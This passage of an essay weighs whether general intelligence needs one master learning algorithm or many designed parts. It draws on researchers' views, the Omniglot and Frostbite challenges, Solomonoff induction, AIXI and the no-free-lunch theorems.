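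Sutskever believes there is a machine learning principle behind all this and has opinions about what it is, but he told Patel that circumstances made it hard to discuss. He hasn't published the idea, so nobody can evaluate it. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* still called his company's product mysterious. Investors seem willing to wait. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reported in October, citing a count by The Economist, that 29 new research laboratories had raised $23 billion in total, with a reported $8 billion for Sutskever's alone. This is decent evidence that investors think important ideas remain to be found, but much weaker evidence that the laboratories will find them.

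If Sutskever is right, the order in the 80-20 claim may be wrong. The field would have built many useful tools around a learning method it still has to replace or repair, and the largest breakthrough could be still to come.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, also thinks a few ideas are missing, and he expects them to fit into a small program. His company, Keen Technologies, works with Richard Sutton. In an early 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, quoted in the profile *John Carmack*, he said the code would be "something that one person could write", meaning tens of thousands of lines rather than millions. In the same interview, he gave a 60 per cent chance of initial success in AGI by 2030.

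He could easily be right about the code, since gradient descent takes one line and a transformer only a few more. But we can infer very little from a program's length about how long it takes to find. The length also leaves out the data, the training environments and the repeated testing, which would take most of the effort under the second reading of the 80-20 claim.

Carmack's own research illustrates the difference. In a talk for Amii, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that AI researchers had become too comfortable with simulations in which the game waits until the program chooses an action. He described a robot that uses a camera and a mechanical joystick to play a real Atari console, which doesn't wait. If the robot took a fifth of a second to see, decide and move, a game running at 60 frames a second would advance 12 frames in that time. A learner that had mastered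 the simulated game could lose the real one because it had never had to cope with that delay.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has made the most cautious version of the claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he wrote that "some combination of learning algorithms, likely yet to be invented" would achieve AGI someday. He wondered whether scaling up existing methods that learn from unlabelled data would help, and looked forward to a model that learns from hundreds of thousands of hours of video. The letter is undated, but it describes an earlier period, since Ng writes that the hype around AGI has died down. He also doesn't say whether his combination would have a dominant core, and without one his view would belong with the third position. Ng's standard is lower than Hassabis's, since he asks only for the mental tasks that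 a typical person can learn, which should leave less to add after the core breakthrough.

### Can anyone name the missing pieces in advance?

The middle position is most useful if its supporters can list the missing pieces before anyone builds them. If the list grows with every advance, they don't know the total against which they are measuring "80 per cent".

Some evidence suggests that the list is stable. Voss's (2002) essay on the core requirements for general intelligence included senses, a coherent way to store the knowledge a system gathers, adaptive ways of acting, and the ability to process patterns in time. Current systems have made a lot of progress on several of these. Hassabis's list, 24 years later, still includes storing what a system learns during use, so people knew about at least one important gap long before anyone could close it.

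There is also evidence that the list of remaining problems grows. Hassabis included consistency in his list in April but not among the candidates he first gave Kantrowitz in January, although that could just be the difference between two conversations. Sutskever's bug example is more convincing because it shows that some failures appear only after a system becomes good enough to attempt the task. Nobody would have complained in 2002 that a program wrote excellent code and then reintroduced its own mistakes, because no program could write excellent code. Sutskever also seems to have changed his emphasis, since Patel gave part of their 2023 interview the heading "New ideas are overrated".

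The best reply from the middle position is that a growing list of symptoms can have only a few causes. Poor generalization could explain the returning bugs, the huge amounts of practice and the uneven performance across fields. If so, one fix would remove many symptoms at once, and the chance of having all ten abilities in the earlier calculation would rise from 11 per cent towards 80.

The best reply from the other side is that a single name, such as "memory", can cover several different problems. An assistant with a good memory has to decide what is worth keeping, connect it with what it already knows, replace it when the facts change and avoid damaging old skills in the process. These could turn out to be four hard problems, and each could contain others. A list of four missing abilities can therefore stay the same for years while researchers find more problems within each one. I find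 this the stronger argument for now, because nobody has yet shown that the missing abilities have a common cause.

One way to settle the matter would be to finalize the list now, write a test for each entry, and see whether a system that passes every test still fails at ordinary work. The tests would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train models specifically to pass them.

Hassabis has proposed a test that doesn't need a list. In his "Einstein Test", described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A pass would be strong evidence that nothing essential to scientific discovery was missing. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because it wouldn't identify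 the missing piece and almost every human would fail too.

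## The case that intelligence is made of many different parts

People who hold the third position think that perception, memory, planning and language need different mechanisms, so even an excellent learning algorithm would be one component among many. Hassabis and Sutskever, by contrast, both expect one learning method to provide most of what general intelligence needs, though they disagree about what is missing.

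### Minsky's robot

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, came to this view by trying to make a robot see. In the 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert began building a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand to copy towers of children's blocks. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, recalls that one approach was to find the edges of a block and piece them together. It kept failing because some edges were hidden or faint, and others belonged to a decoration on the surface. Another researcher might look for whole surfaces by their texture and shading, which sometimes worked. The group eventually combined several methods, which made the robot more robust but never really reliable.

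Minsky decided that programmers' usual aim of finding one good method and removing its last bug was wrong for minds. You can recognise a friend by face, voice, posture, gait or hair, so if one of these fails, you can use another. If three methods each work 80 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three fail only 0.8 per cent of the time. The advantage is smaller in practice, because bad light spoils your view of someone's face, posture and hair at once. You also have to know which method to trust. Minsky suspected that some parts of the brain learn when to use a method and others learn when to suppress it.

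Minsky's 1986 book, *The Society of Mind*, turned this into a theory. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) explains that an "agent" is any piece of the mind simple enough to understand, and an "agency" is a group of agents that can do something harder. The robot's Builder agency needed Move, See, Grasp and hundreds of other little programs. Agents can store knowledge in different forms, so most of them couldn't interpret each other's messages. Minsky's solution was the K-line, an agent that switches on a set of other agents. When you solve a problem, a new K-line records which agents were active, and it switches them on again when you face a similar problem. Recognising an apple similarly activates the right colour in one agency and the right taste in another, without a common language between the two.

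Minsky wrote that the brain rests on "hundreds or perhaps even thousands" of principles, because evolution kept adding parts to correct the faults of older ones. His evidence was the index of any large neuroscience textbook, which lists hundreds of brain parts that do different things. A list of parts doesn't show how many learning mechanisms produced them, though Minsky called this evidence perfectly clear. His theory had also had little testing. Seventeen years after *The Society of Mind* came out, Push Singh noted that few people had tried to implement much of it.

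Minsky had tried the alternative first. His 1954 doctoral thesis describes a machine with about 400 vacuum tubes that imitated a randomly connected network of neurons and could simulate a rat learning its way through a maze. But harder problems took longer, and larger networks sometimes performed worse, so he started to think about solving problems from the top down. Kaplan's measurements of language models later showed steady gains from larger networks, so the poor performance of larger networks is now a weak reason to prefer the top-down approach.

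### Parts that depend on each other

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put more weight on how the parts depend on each other. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he compared them to organs. Removing someone's heart kills them rather than making them slightly less efficient. He described intelligence as a "supersystem" with five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation), and he didn't expect the higher levels to emerge automatically from the lowest.

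Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of leaving out a level with a story about researchers who don't know how to add and try to build an adding machine by listing the answers. For two 32-bit numbers, the list needs 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. Someone who knows the lower level can add column by column. Each column has two digits and a carry, all either 0 or 1, so a table with eight rows covers every case, and the machine uses it 32 times. Yudkowsky suspected that many of AI's troubles with common sense arose in a similar way, because researchers were listing high-level facts that people work out from a lower level.

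The example supports his opponents nearly as well as it supports him, because the lower level that fixes the adding machine is a single short procedure. A learner that could discover carrying from examples wouldn't need anyone to supply that level, and believers in the scaling hypothesis expect a large network to make discoveries of this kind.

Yudkowsky accepted that, given enough computing power, people can train neural networks on any problem where small improvements lead towards the answer. But he denied that this amounts to general intelligence: "Genericity is not the same as generality". He came close to accepting the existence claim but rejected the sufficiency claim.

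Part of his case comes from genetics. Suppose an eye needs five independent genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene is present in 20 per cent of people. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complicated machinery must therefore be almost universal within a species, and the difference between a brilliant person and an average one is minor compared with what they share. So you can't learn how much machinery intelligence needs by studying what makes some people cleverer than others.

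He later sounded more sympathetic to a common mechanism. In the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he calls it very plausible that most of the cortex does "more or less the same thing". This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier paper, since the cortex is only part of the brain and uniform tissue could learn different jobs. But it differs greatly from his earlier warnings against looking for a single essence of intelligence.

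### What people bring to a new task

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes the many-parts view easier to test. It argues that people learn quickly because they already have models of how the world works, and that machines will need such models too. It calls the earliest of these models "start-up software" and concentrates on those for physics and psychology.

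They use "intuitive physics" to mean knowledge such as that solid objects don't pass through each other. They suggest that the mind runs something like the physics engine in a video game, a rough simulator that predicts how objects will move. You can look at a wobbly tower of wooden blocks and judge whether it will fall, or what would happen if somebody glued two blocks together or replaced one with lead. PhysNet, a neural network from Facebook, learned to make the first judgment by training on between 100,000 and 200,000 simulated scenes of two to four cubes. It did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better than them on simulated ones. But it had learned only to judge whether towers would fall, and would have needed more training to answer a question about glue.

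Intuitive psychology is the ability to work out what others want and believe. Suppose Anna walks towards a box and Ben blocks her way. Ben seems to be hindering her, but if the box contains something dangerous that Anna doesn't know about, he is helping. If she knows about the danger and wants the box anyway, he is being paternalistic. A program that represents goals and beliefs can handle all three versions with the same reasoning, while one that relies on visual cues needs another exception for each.

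Lake and colleagues say explicitly that they are agnostic about where these abilities come from, though their paper is often read as a demand for built-in knowledge. Experience may produce some of the abilities. They claim that a person or machine must already have them when it meets a new task, and a single learning algorithm could in principle produce them.

They proposed two challenges, one with handwritten characters and one with a video game.

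### The characters challenge

In the characters challenge, people see one example of an unfamiliar letter and have to find it among 20 letters drawn by somebody else. They get this wrong at most 4.5 per cent of the time. They can also copy the letter in a new style, break it into pen strokes and invent other letters for the same alphabet.

Lake and two colleagues built a program for these tasks called Bayesian Program Learning, or BPL. It represents each letter as a small program that draws the letter by combining simple strokes. Given a new image, BPL looks for a drawing program that could plausibly have produced it. The researchers supplied the idea that letters consist of strokes, and the system learned what strokes are usually like from 30 other alphabets. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent.

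Three years later, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, compared BPL with newer neural networks. The prototypical network, a leading type, had an error rate of 13.7 per cent when trained on the same 30 alphabets. With only five alphabets, its error rate rose to about 30 per cent, while BPL's stayed near 4. Rotating the training characters to create four times as many classes cut the network's error rate to 6 per cent, and a different network that was also trained on distorted images reached 1.5. Neural networks could therefore match people, but they needed far more training examples than BPL.

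BPL learned from recordings of people drawing the letters as well as from images, while the networks had only the images, so some of BPL's advantage may come from better data rather than better structure.

There has been progress since. *The Omniglot challenge* pointed out that no new system had attempted all five tasks. A year later, *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) tested a single model that combines neural networks with symbolic structure on four of them, using alphabets the model had never seen. BPL still held the record on the hardest version of the recognition task, without artificially enlarged training data, when *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) proposed a new network for it.

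### The Frostbite challenge

Frostbite is an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before the temperature drops to zero. In 2015, a system called DQN learned dozens of Atari games by reinforcement learning, training separately for each one. After 924 hours of Frostbite, it scored less than 10 per cent as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Two of Lake's co-authors, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game. Within 20 minutes, both had beaten the professional's average of 4,335 points.

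A reviewer objected that comparing people with DQN was unfair, because people arrive with years of relevant experience and DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this difference was their point.

General methods can now achieve high scores in the game. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists 631,379 points for MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the game and plans with it, and marks this as above the human world record. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Scores after two hours of play are much lower.

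| Player | Experience of the game | Frostbite score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | 65 |
| EfficientZero | about 2 hours | 296 |
| Dreamer | about 2 hours | 3,377 |
| Professional gamer | about 2 hours | 4,335 |
| MuZero | over 10 years | 631,379 |

The Dreamer score comes from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and looks like a near miss, but scores on this game are hard to rely on. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that a rerun of a similar agent, STORM, scored 258.5 points instead of the published 1,316. Across Atari games, machines have become much faster at learning. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports an agent that reached human level on a combined measure after two hours of play per game, although no agent had yet done so on all 26 games in the set.

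Large pretrained models could meet the reviewer's objection, since they start with a lot of background knowledge. So far they play badly. In *AtariBench* (2026), models that handle both images and text did worse than specialised agents on the 16 games the two groups had in common. But the specialists had trained on those games, so the result is weak evidence about which would learn a new game faster.

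None of these scores measures the flexibility that Lake and his co-authors cared about most. They suggested asking a Frostbite player to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. A person can switch to either goal immediately, but an agent that has learned only which moves lead to high scores would need more training.

### Designs with separate parts

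Most people who now want several mechanisms would keep neural networks as one of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues for innate structure and for combining networks with symbols, meaning the explicit variables and rules of ordinary programming. The rule "x + 0 = x" applies to any number, whereas a network has to generalize from the numbers in its training data. Lake and colleagues credit Marcus with raising the related problem, years earlier, of how a network can take in a new kind of object. In Frostbite, for instance, bears appear only in the later levels.

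François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, wants to combine deep learning with program search. A program search tries combinations of simple operations until it finds a program that fits the examples. With 50 possible operations and ten steps, there are 50¹⁰ programs, or about 10¹⁷, which is too many to try. If a neural network can narrow the choice to three likely operations at each step, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, programs remain. But the network might leave out the right operation. If it keeps the right one 95 per cent of the time at each step, the correct program stays in the search only about 60 per cent of the time.

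*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the two working together. The researchers gave language models records of Atari play and had them write a program that simulates each game. On Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long plans, the simulator's accuracy at predicting the next state was 48.7 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for an earlier method. Even at the higher accuracy, a planner that has to look ten moves ahead would still go wrong very quickly.

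Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has proposed a design with separate modules for perception, a world model, cost, memory and action. A robot built this way might carry a tray of drinks through a doorway. Its perception module estimates where everything is, and its memory keeps track of it. The action module proposes a movement, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module assigns a high cost to any prediction that includes broken glass. The robot then looks for a movement with a lower cost. People choose how to divide the system into modules, but gradient descent could still train them.

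Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, pictures general capability as a collection of services. One system might translate, another design circuits and a third check the designs. Together they could cover the range of human work, though no single system could do all of it. His proposal describes how people might organise AI more than how any part of it learns, so a single learning method could still produce every service.

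Luke Muehlhauser made a similar prediction in 2013, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which he contrasted with a system designed for safety from the ground up. His prediction is about what would be easiest to build, and it could be right even if a simple algorithm for general intelligence exists.

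### Learned parts and designed parts

The main reply to these arguments is that a single learning process can produce specialised parts. If it can, finding many parts in a brain or a successful AI system doesn't show that anyone has to design them.

A toy example shows how this can happen. A learner has two adjustable numbers, 0.4 and 0.6, and sees cases where the right answer is either 0 or 1. In each case, whichever number is closer to the right answer moves halfway towards it. When the answer is 0, the 0.4 becomes 0.2. When the answer is 1, the 0.6 becomes 0.8. After one more case of each kind, they are 0.1 and 0.9. Each number is now specialised for one answer, although the same rule adjusts both and nobody assigned them different roles.

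The toy example also gives some support to the argument for design. If both numbers moved on every case, and the two answers kept alternating, each number would swing between about a third and two thirds, and neither would specialise. The specialists appear only because the rule makes the numbers compete. In use, the learner would also need a way to choose between them before the answer was available. So one process can create parts, but somebody may have to set up the right conditions, and it isn't obvious how much design that takes.

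*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* distinguishes compact intelligence, built on one master algorithm, from ensemble intelligence, made of many different parts, and cites face recognition as evidence for the ensemble. Damage to one area of an adult's brain can destroy the ability to tell faces apart while leaving recognition of other objects mostly intact. At six months, babies are about as good with monkey faces as with human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay takes this narrowing as evidence against a general algorithm for perception, but a general algorithm could equally narrow in this way if nearly every face it learned from were human. The essay also allows that an ensemble might create narrow specialists as it needs them, which would make it hard to distinguish from a compact intelligence.

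Experiments that remove a part have the same weakness. Lake and his colleagues disabled each of BPL's main ingredients in turn and found that all of them contributed. This shows that BPL relies on them, but a different system might have learned them.

A better experiment would vary the amount of data. Researchers could give a neural network and BPL the same images and drawing recordings, starting with one alphabet and working up to 30. If the network matched BPL after about as many alphabets as a schoolchild sees, that would suggest a general learner can acquire the structure built into BPL. If it matched BPL only after thousands of artificial variations, there would be a strong case for designing structure in wherever data is scarce.

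Another approach is to delete a part and see whether training restores it. Researchers could find the weights that a trained network depends on for recognising faces, reset them to random values and resume ordinary training. If a part specialised for faces reappeared, especially in a different place, that would show that the learning process can produce one. If it never came back, the original might have depended on lucky starting weights or on something in the design.

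The benefit of a hand-designed part can also depend on the size of the network. Suppose a small general network fails on 20 per cent of tasks, and one of the same size with a hand-designed memory fails on 10 per cent. If larger versions fail on 6 and 5 per cent, the designed memory mostly reduced the computing power needed. If they fail on 15 and 5 per cent, the memory supplies something the general network is not learning, and anyone who still believes in a single algorithm would have to say how much larger the network needs to be.

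## What mathematics says about a universal learner

Experiments can show whether a particular network needs hand-designed parts, but not whether a universal learner is possible. Mathematicians have worked on that question since the 1960s, and their two best-known answers seem to contradict each other. Ray Solomonoff described a single method that learns to predict anything a computer could generate. David Wolpert proved that no learner does better than guessing on average across all possible problems. Both results are correct, and they are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the world.

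### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method, which he published in 1964, treats the data as a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next one. It needs a reference machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) goes through the steps. Every program for the reference machine is a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method then discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0:

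$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}, \qquad P(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Here $x$ is the data so far, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length.

Suppose the data are 010101. The second bit rules out a 5-bit program that prints only 0s. A 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever and a 15-bit program that prints 01 three times and then only 1s both fit the data. (I have made up the lengths, and a real calculation would include every other program.) The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the chance that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

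The weights' preference for simplicity is not arbitrary, because it follows from treating all programs equally. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits. If a program is complete after 3 bits, the other 7 can be anything, so 128 of the 1,024 strings are the same program, which gives it a share of an eighth, or 2⁻³.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the method's errors. Suppose a source generates the data, perhaps with some randomness, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The result, as Hutter gives it in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, is

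$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. $M_t$ is the probability that the method gives to a 1 at step $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the true probability. For a source with K = 1,000, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, however long the sequence goes on. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so on average the method can be that far out no more than about 1,400 times. Over the first million predictions, the typical error is at most about 0.02.

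The proof assumes that the true source is one of the hypotheses, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The method therefore always assigns the data at least about 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the source assigns them. If K = 1,000, the source's probability is at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the method's, and each poor prediction moves the ratio closer to that limit.

Hutter also proved a limit on the number of wrong guesses. If the source has K = 1,000 and isn't random, the method guesses wrong at most about 693 times. If a source with the same K is random enough that someone who knew its probabilities would still guess wrong a million times, the method guesses wrong at most about 38,000 times more than that person.

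These guarantees are remarkable for a single rule with no knowledge of the subject. But 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of text. For a source that takes a billion bits to describe, the limit on the squared error would be 347 million, so the method could need an enormous amount of data to learn something complicated. The guarantees therefore support the claim that a master algorithm exists much more than the claim that it would be enough for general intelligence.

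The method also can't run on any computer. To find the weight of the data, you would have to know which programs eventually print them, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of these in advance. If you kept running more programs for longer, the total weight you found would rise towards the true value, but you would never know how close you were. Even if every program finished quickly, testing all of the roughly 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

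The choice of reference machine has a limited effect, at least on prediction. If a 5,000-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs, switching between them adds at most 5,000 to K and about 1,733 to the limit on the squared error. That could mean many extra mistakes, but the number is fixed, so the method still learns eventually.

### AIXI

An intelligent system also has to decide what to do. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent that he named AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Each program is now a hypothesis about the agent's environment: it takes the agent's actions as input and prints what the agent would observe and earn. AIXI follows whichever policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the most across all these programs when each counts according to its weight:

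$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)} \sum_{t} \gamma_t\, r_t(p,\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $r_t(p,\pi)$ is the reward at step $t$ if the agent follows $\pi$ in the environment $p$ simulates, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. After each step, AIXI drops the programs that predicted the observation or reward incorrectly and chooses again using the rest.

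Suppose AIXI has one move left and two programs remain. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives 1 point and the right gives none. In the 12-bit program, the right button gives 3 points and the left gives none. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI presses left, because that earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, while pressing right earns 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

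Hutter and Shane Legg turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its average reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. This looks like a mathematical version of the sufficiency claim, in which a short formula and unlimited computing power produce the greatest possible intelligence.

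However, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI is optimal only relative to its reference machine. In their main example, they take any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that favours one particular environment. This environment seems normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else.

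Suppose this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, and average rewards range from 0 to 1. Disobeying the policy is then worth at most 0.01, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects to earn more than that by obeying. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because it would have to disobey to test it. In one of Leike and Hutter's cases, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but sticks to a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, when tossing a coin would get about half.

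A bad reference machine does much more damage to AIXI than to Solomonoff induction, because a predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent's choices determine which data it gets. Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen machine can bring AIXI's intelligence score as close as you like to the lowest possible. You can also choose the measure so that doing nothing scores close to the highest possible.

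One remedy would be to allow only "natural" reference machines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of these. You might require that a reference machine and an ordinary machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. In the example with a weight of 99 per cent, the bad machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. The requirement therefore might not exclude the bad machine.

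Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does. Its average performance eventually approaches the best available from wherever it has ended up, whichever reference machine is used. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to take exploratory actions even when it expects them to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. It can also meet the definition of success by falling into a trap and then doing as well as possible from there.

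AIXI is even further from being computable than Solomonoff induction. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a computer with unlimited time could approach Solomonoff's predictions by repeatedly revising its estimates. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), this is impossible for AIXI but possible for a version that comes within a chosen margin of the best reward. AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, still depends on the reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes starting weights that stop AIXItl from taking any action.

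Even an agent with unlimited computing power can fail to learn if its initial assumptions stop it from collecting the data that would correct them. This is a problem for the view that a general learner and a reward signal would be enough for general intelligence.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert's 1996 theorem is about learning from labelled examples. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled yes or no. Eight functions (2³) assign a label to every input. If you learn that A is yes and B is no, two functions remain, one with C as yes and the other with C as no. Any guess about C is right for one and wrong for the other, so every learner averages 50 per cent.

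More data doesn't help. If there are 100 inputs, each labeled yes or no, and you have seen 90 of the labels, 1,024 functions fit those labels. For any unseen input, exactly half of these functions give the label yes, even if all 90 labels you saw were yes.

The theorem measures accuracy only on inputs the learner hasn't seen. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that this leaves out the ability to reproduce the training examples, which people aren't usually interested in. In 1997, he and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search. Averaged over every possible landscape, a program that looks for the highest point by walking uphill finds it no faster than one that walks downhill, provided that neither revisits a place.

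Averaging over all functions treats each as equally likely, which is the same as assuming that a separate coin toss decided every label. You then can't infer anything about the other labels from the ones you have seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for 1,000 years. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. The theorem correctly describes a world in which learning is impossible, but there isn't much reason to think we live in one.

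The no-free-lunch theorems don't support the view that intelligence has many parts any more than the view that it has one, although people often cite them as a reason to design a separate learner for each field. A thousand specialised learners and a rule for choosing between them are together a single learner, which also averages 50 per cent on unseen inputs.

No learner succeeds at everything, even if we don't assume that all functions are equally likely. The stronger claim that all learners are equivalent does need that assumption. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that the assumption is unmotivated, so the stronger claim has little force.

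Any learner that is an actual program will fail completely on some sequence that another program can generate. That other program need only be slightly longer than the learner, because it can run the learner and write the opposite of each bit the learner predicts. Solomonoff's method avoids this only because no computer can run it, so no program can generate the sequence that would defeat it. The closest everyday equivalent to such a sequence is an opponent who has studied your habits. Photographs and sentences aren't usually designed to defeat whoever is learning from them, so this result matters little for a learner that only has to be good at the things people do.

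### The structure of real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give the best-developed modern reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They argue that data from very different fields share a kind of simplicity, and that neural networks already favour it. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data.

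Almost all random data are complex in this sense. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Real data are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they shuffled the data first, the program reduced it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text.

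Researchers tested whether a network's preferences carry over between fields by training convolutional networks, which were designed for pictures, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts. They turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each feature. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special relationship, so the networks' main assumption about pictures was useless. The networks still did well, and a mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

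They also tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on sequences of numbers generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability the model gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. Larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.

A model could have learned this preference from its training data, so Goldblum and colleagues repeated the test with untrained GPT-2 models, which had random weights. Each model generated binary sequences of 100 symbols, and the researchers measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated.

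| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Purely random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | about 98.0 |
| GPT-2, trained (smallest) | 60.81 |
| GPT-2, trained (largest) | 46.34 |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically very clear but small. The average would be the same if about one output in 270 were a single symbol repeated 100 times and the rest were random. Chance would produce such a sequence far less often, so the untrained network does have a preference for simplicity. But most of the preference in the trained models came from training on human-written text, so the experiment is weaker evidence for a built-in general bias than the headline result suggests.

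Another of their arguments concerns the person who picks a suitable learner for each problem. An automatic procedure could do this by trying many models and keeping the one that scores best on a set of labelled examples that it held back from training. You might worry that with enough models, one would score well by luck. The standard limit on the gap between a model's score on those examples and its true accuracy is

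$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $N$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of held-back examples and $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails. For 100 million models, 20,000 examples and a 1 per cent chance of failure, Goldblum and colleagues report a gap of less than 3.4 percentage points. The formula actually gives about 2.4, so their figure is on the safe side. Even 10¹⁶ models would raise it only to about 3.2.

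This weakens the argument that every new problem needs an expert to choose the learner. But with 100 held-back examples instead of 20,000, the limit on the gap is about 34 points, which is almost useless. A person who learns a firm's filing system from a few examples can't be choosing between 100 million methods in this way, unless earlier experience has ruled out nearly all of them. Training 100 million models would also be extremely expensive, and Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical.

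They tried a more practical version with image networks. GoogLeNet is a small network that does well on the CIFAR collections of small photographs, while ViT and Swin are larger transformers that do better on ImageNet, which has far more images. They combined the outputs of a small network and a large one, and added a penalty for relying on the large one.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
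|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

Each combination performed nearly as well as the better of its two networks on every dataset, although GoogLeNet with ViT fell about three points short on CIFAR-100. This shows that one system can handle both small and large amounts of data. It is less clear whether this counts as one learner, because people designed the two networks in each combination separately. The same results could also support the view that intelligence needs many parts.

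Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that several of their experiments only demonstrate an idea, and that nobody can prove mathematically that all real data are simple. They also say that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't run many simple algorithms that would generalize well. A preference for simplicity doesn't help if the right answer is a simple procedure that the network can't run.

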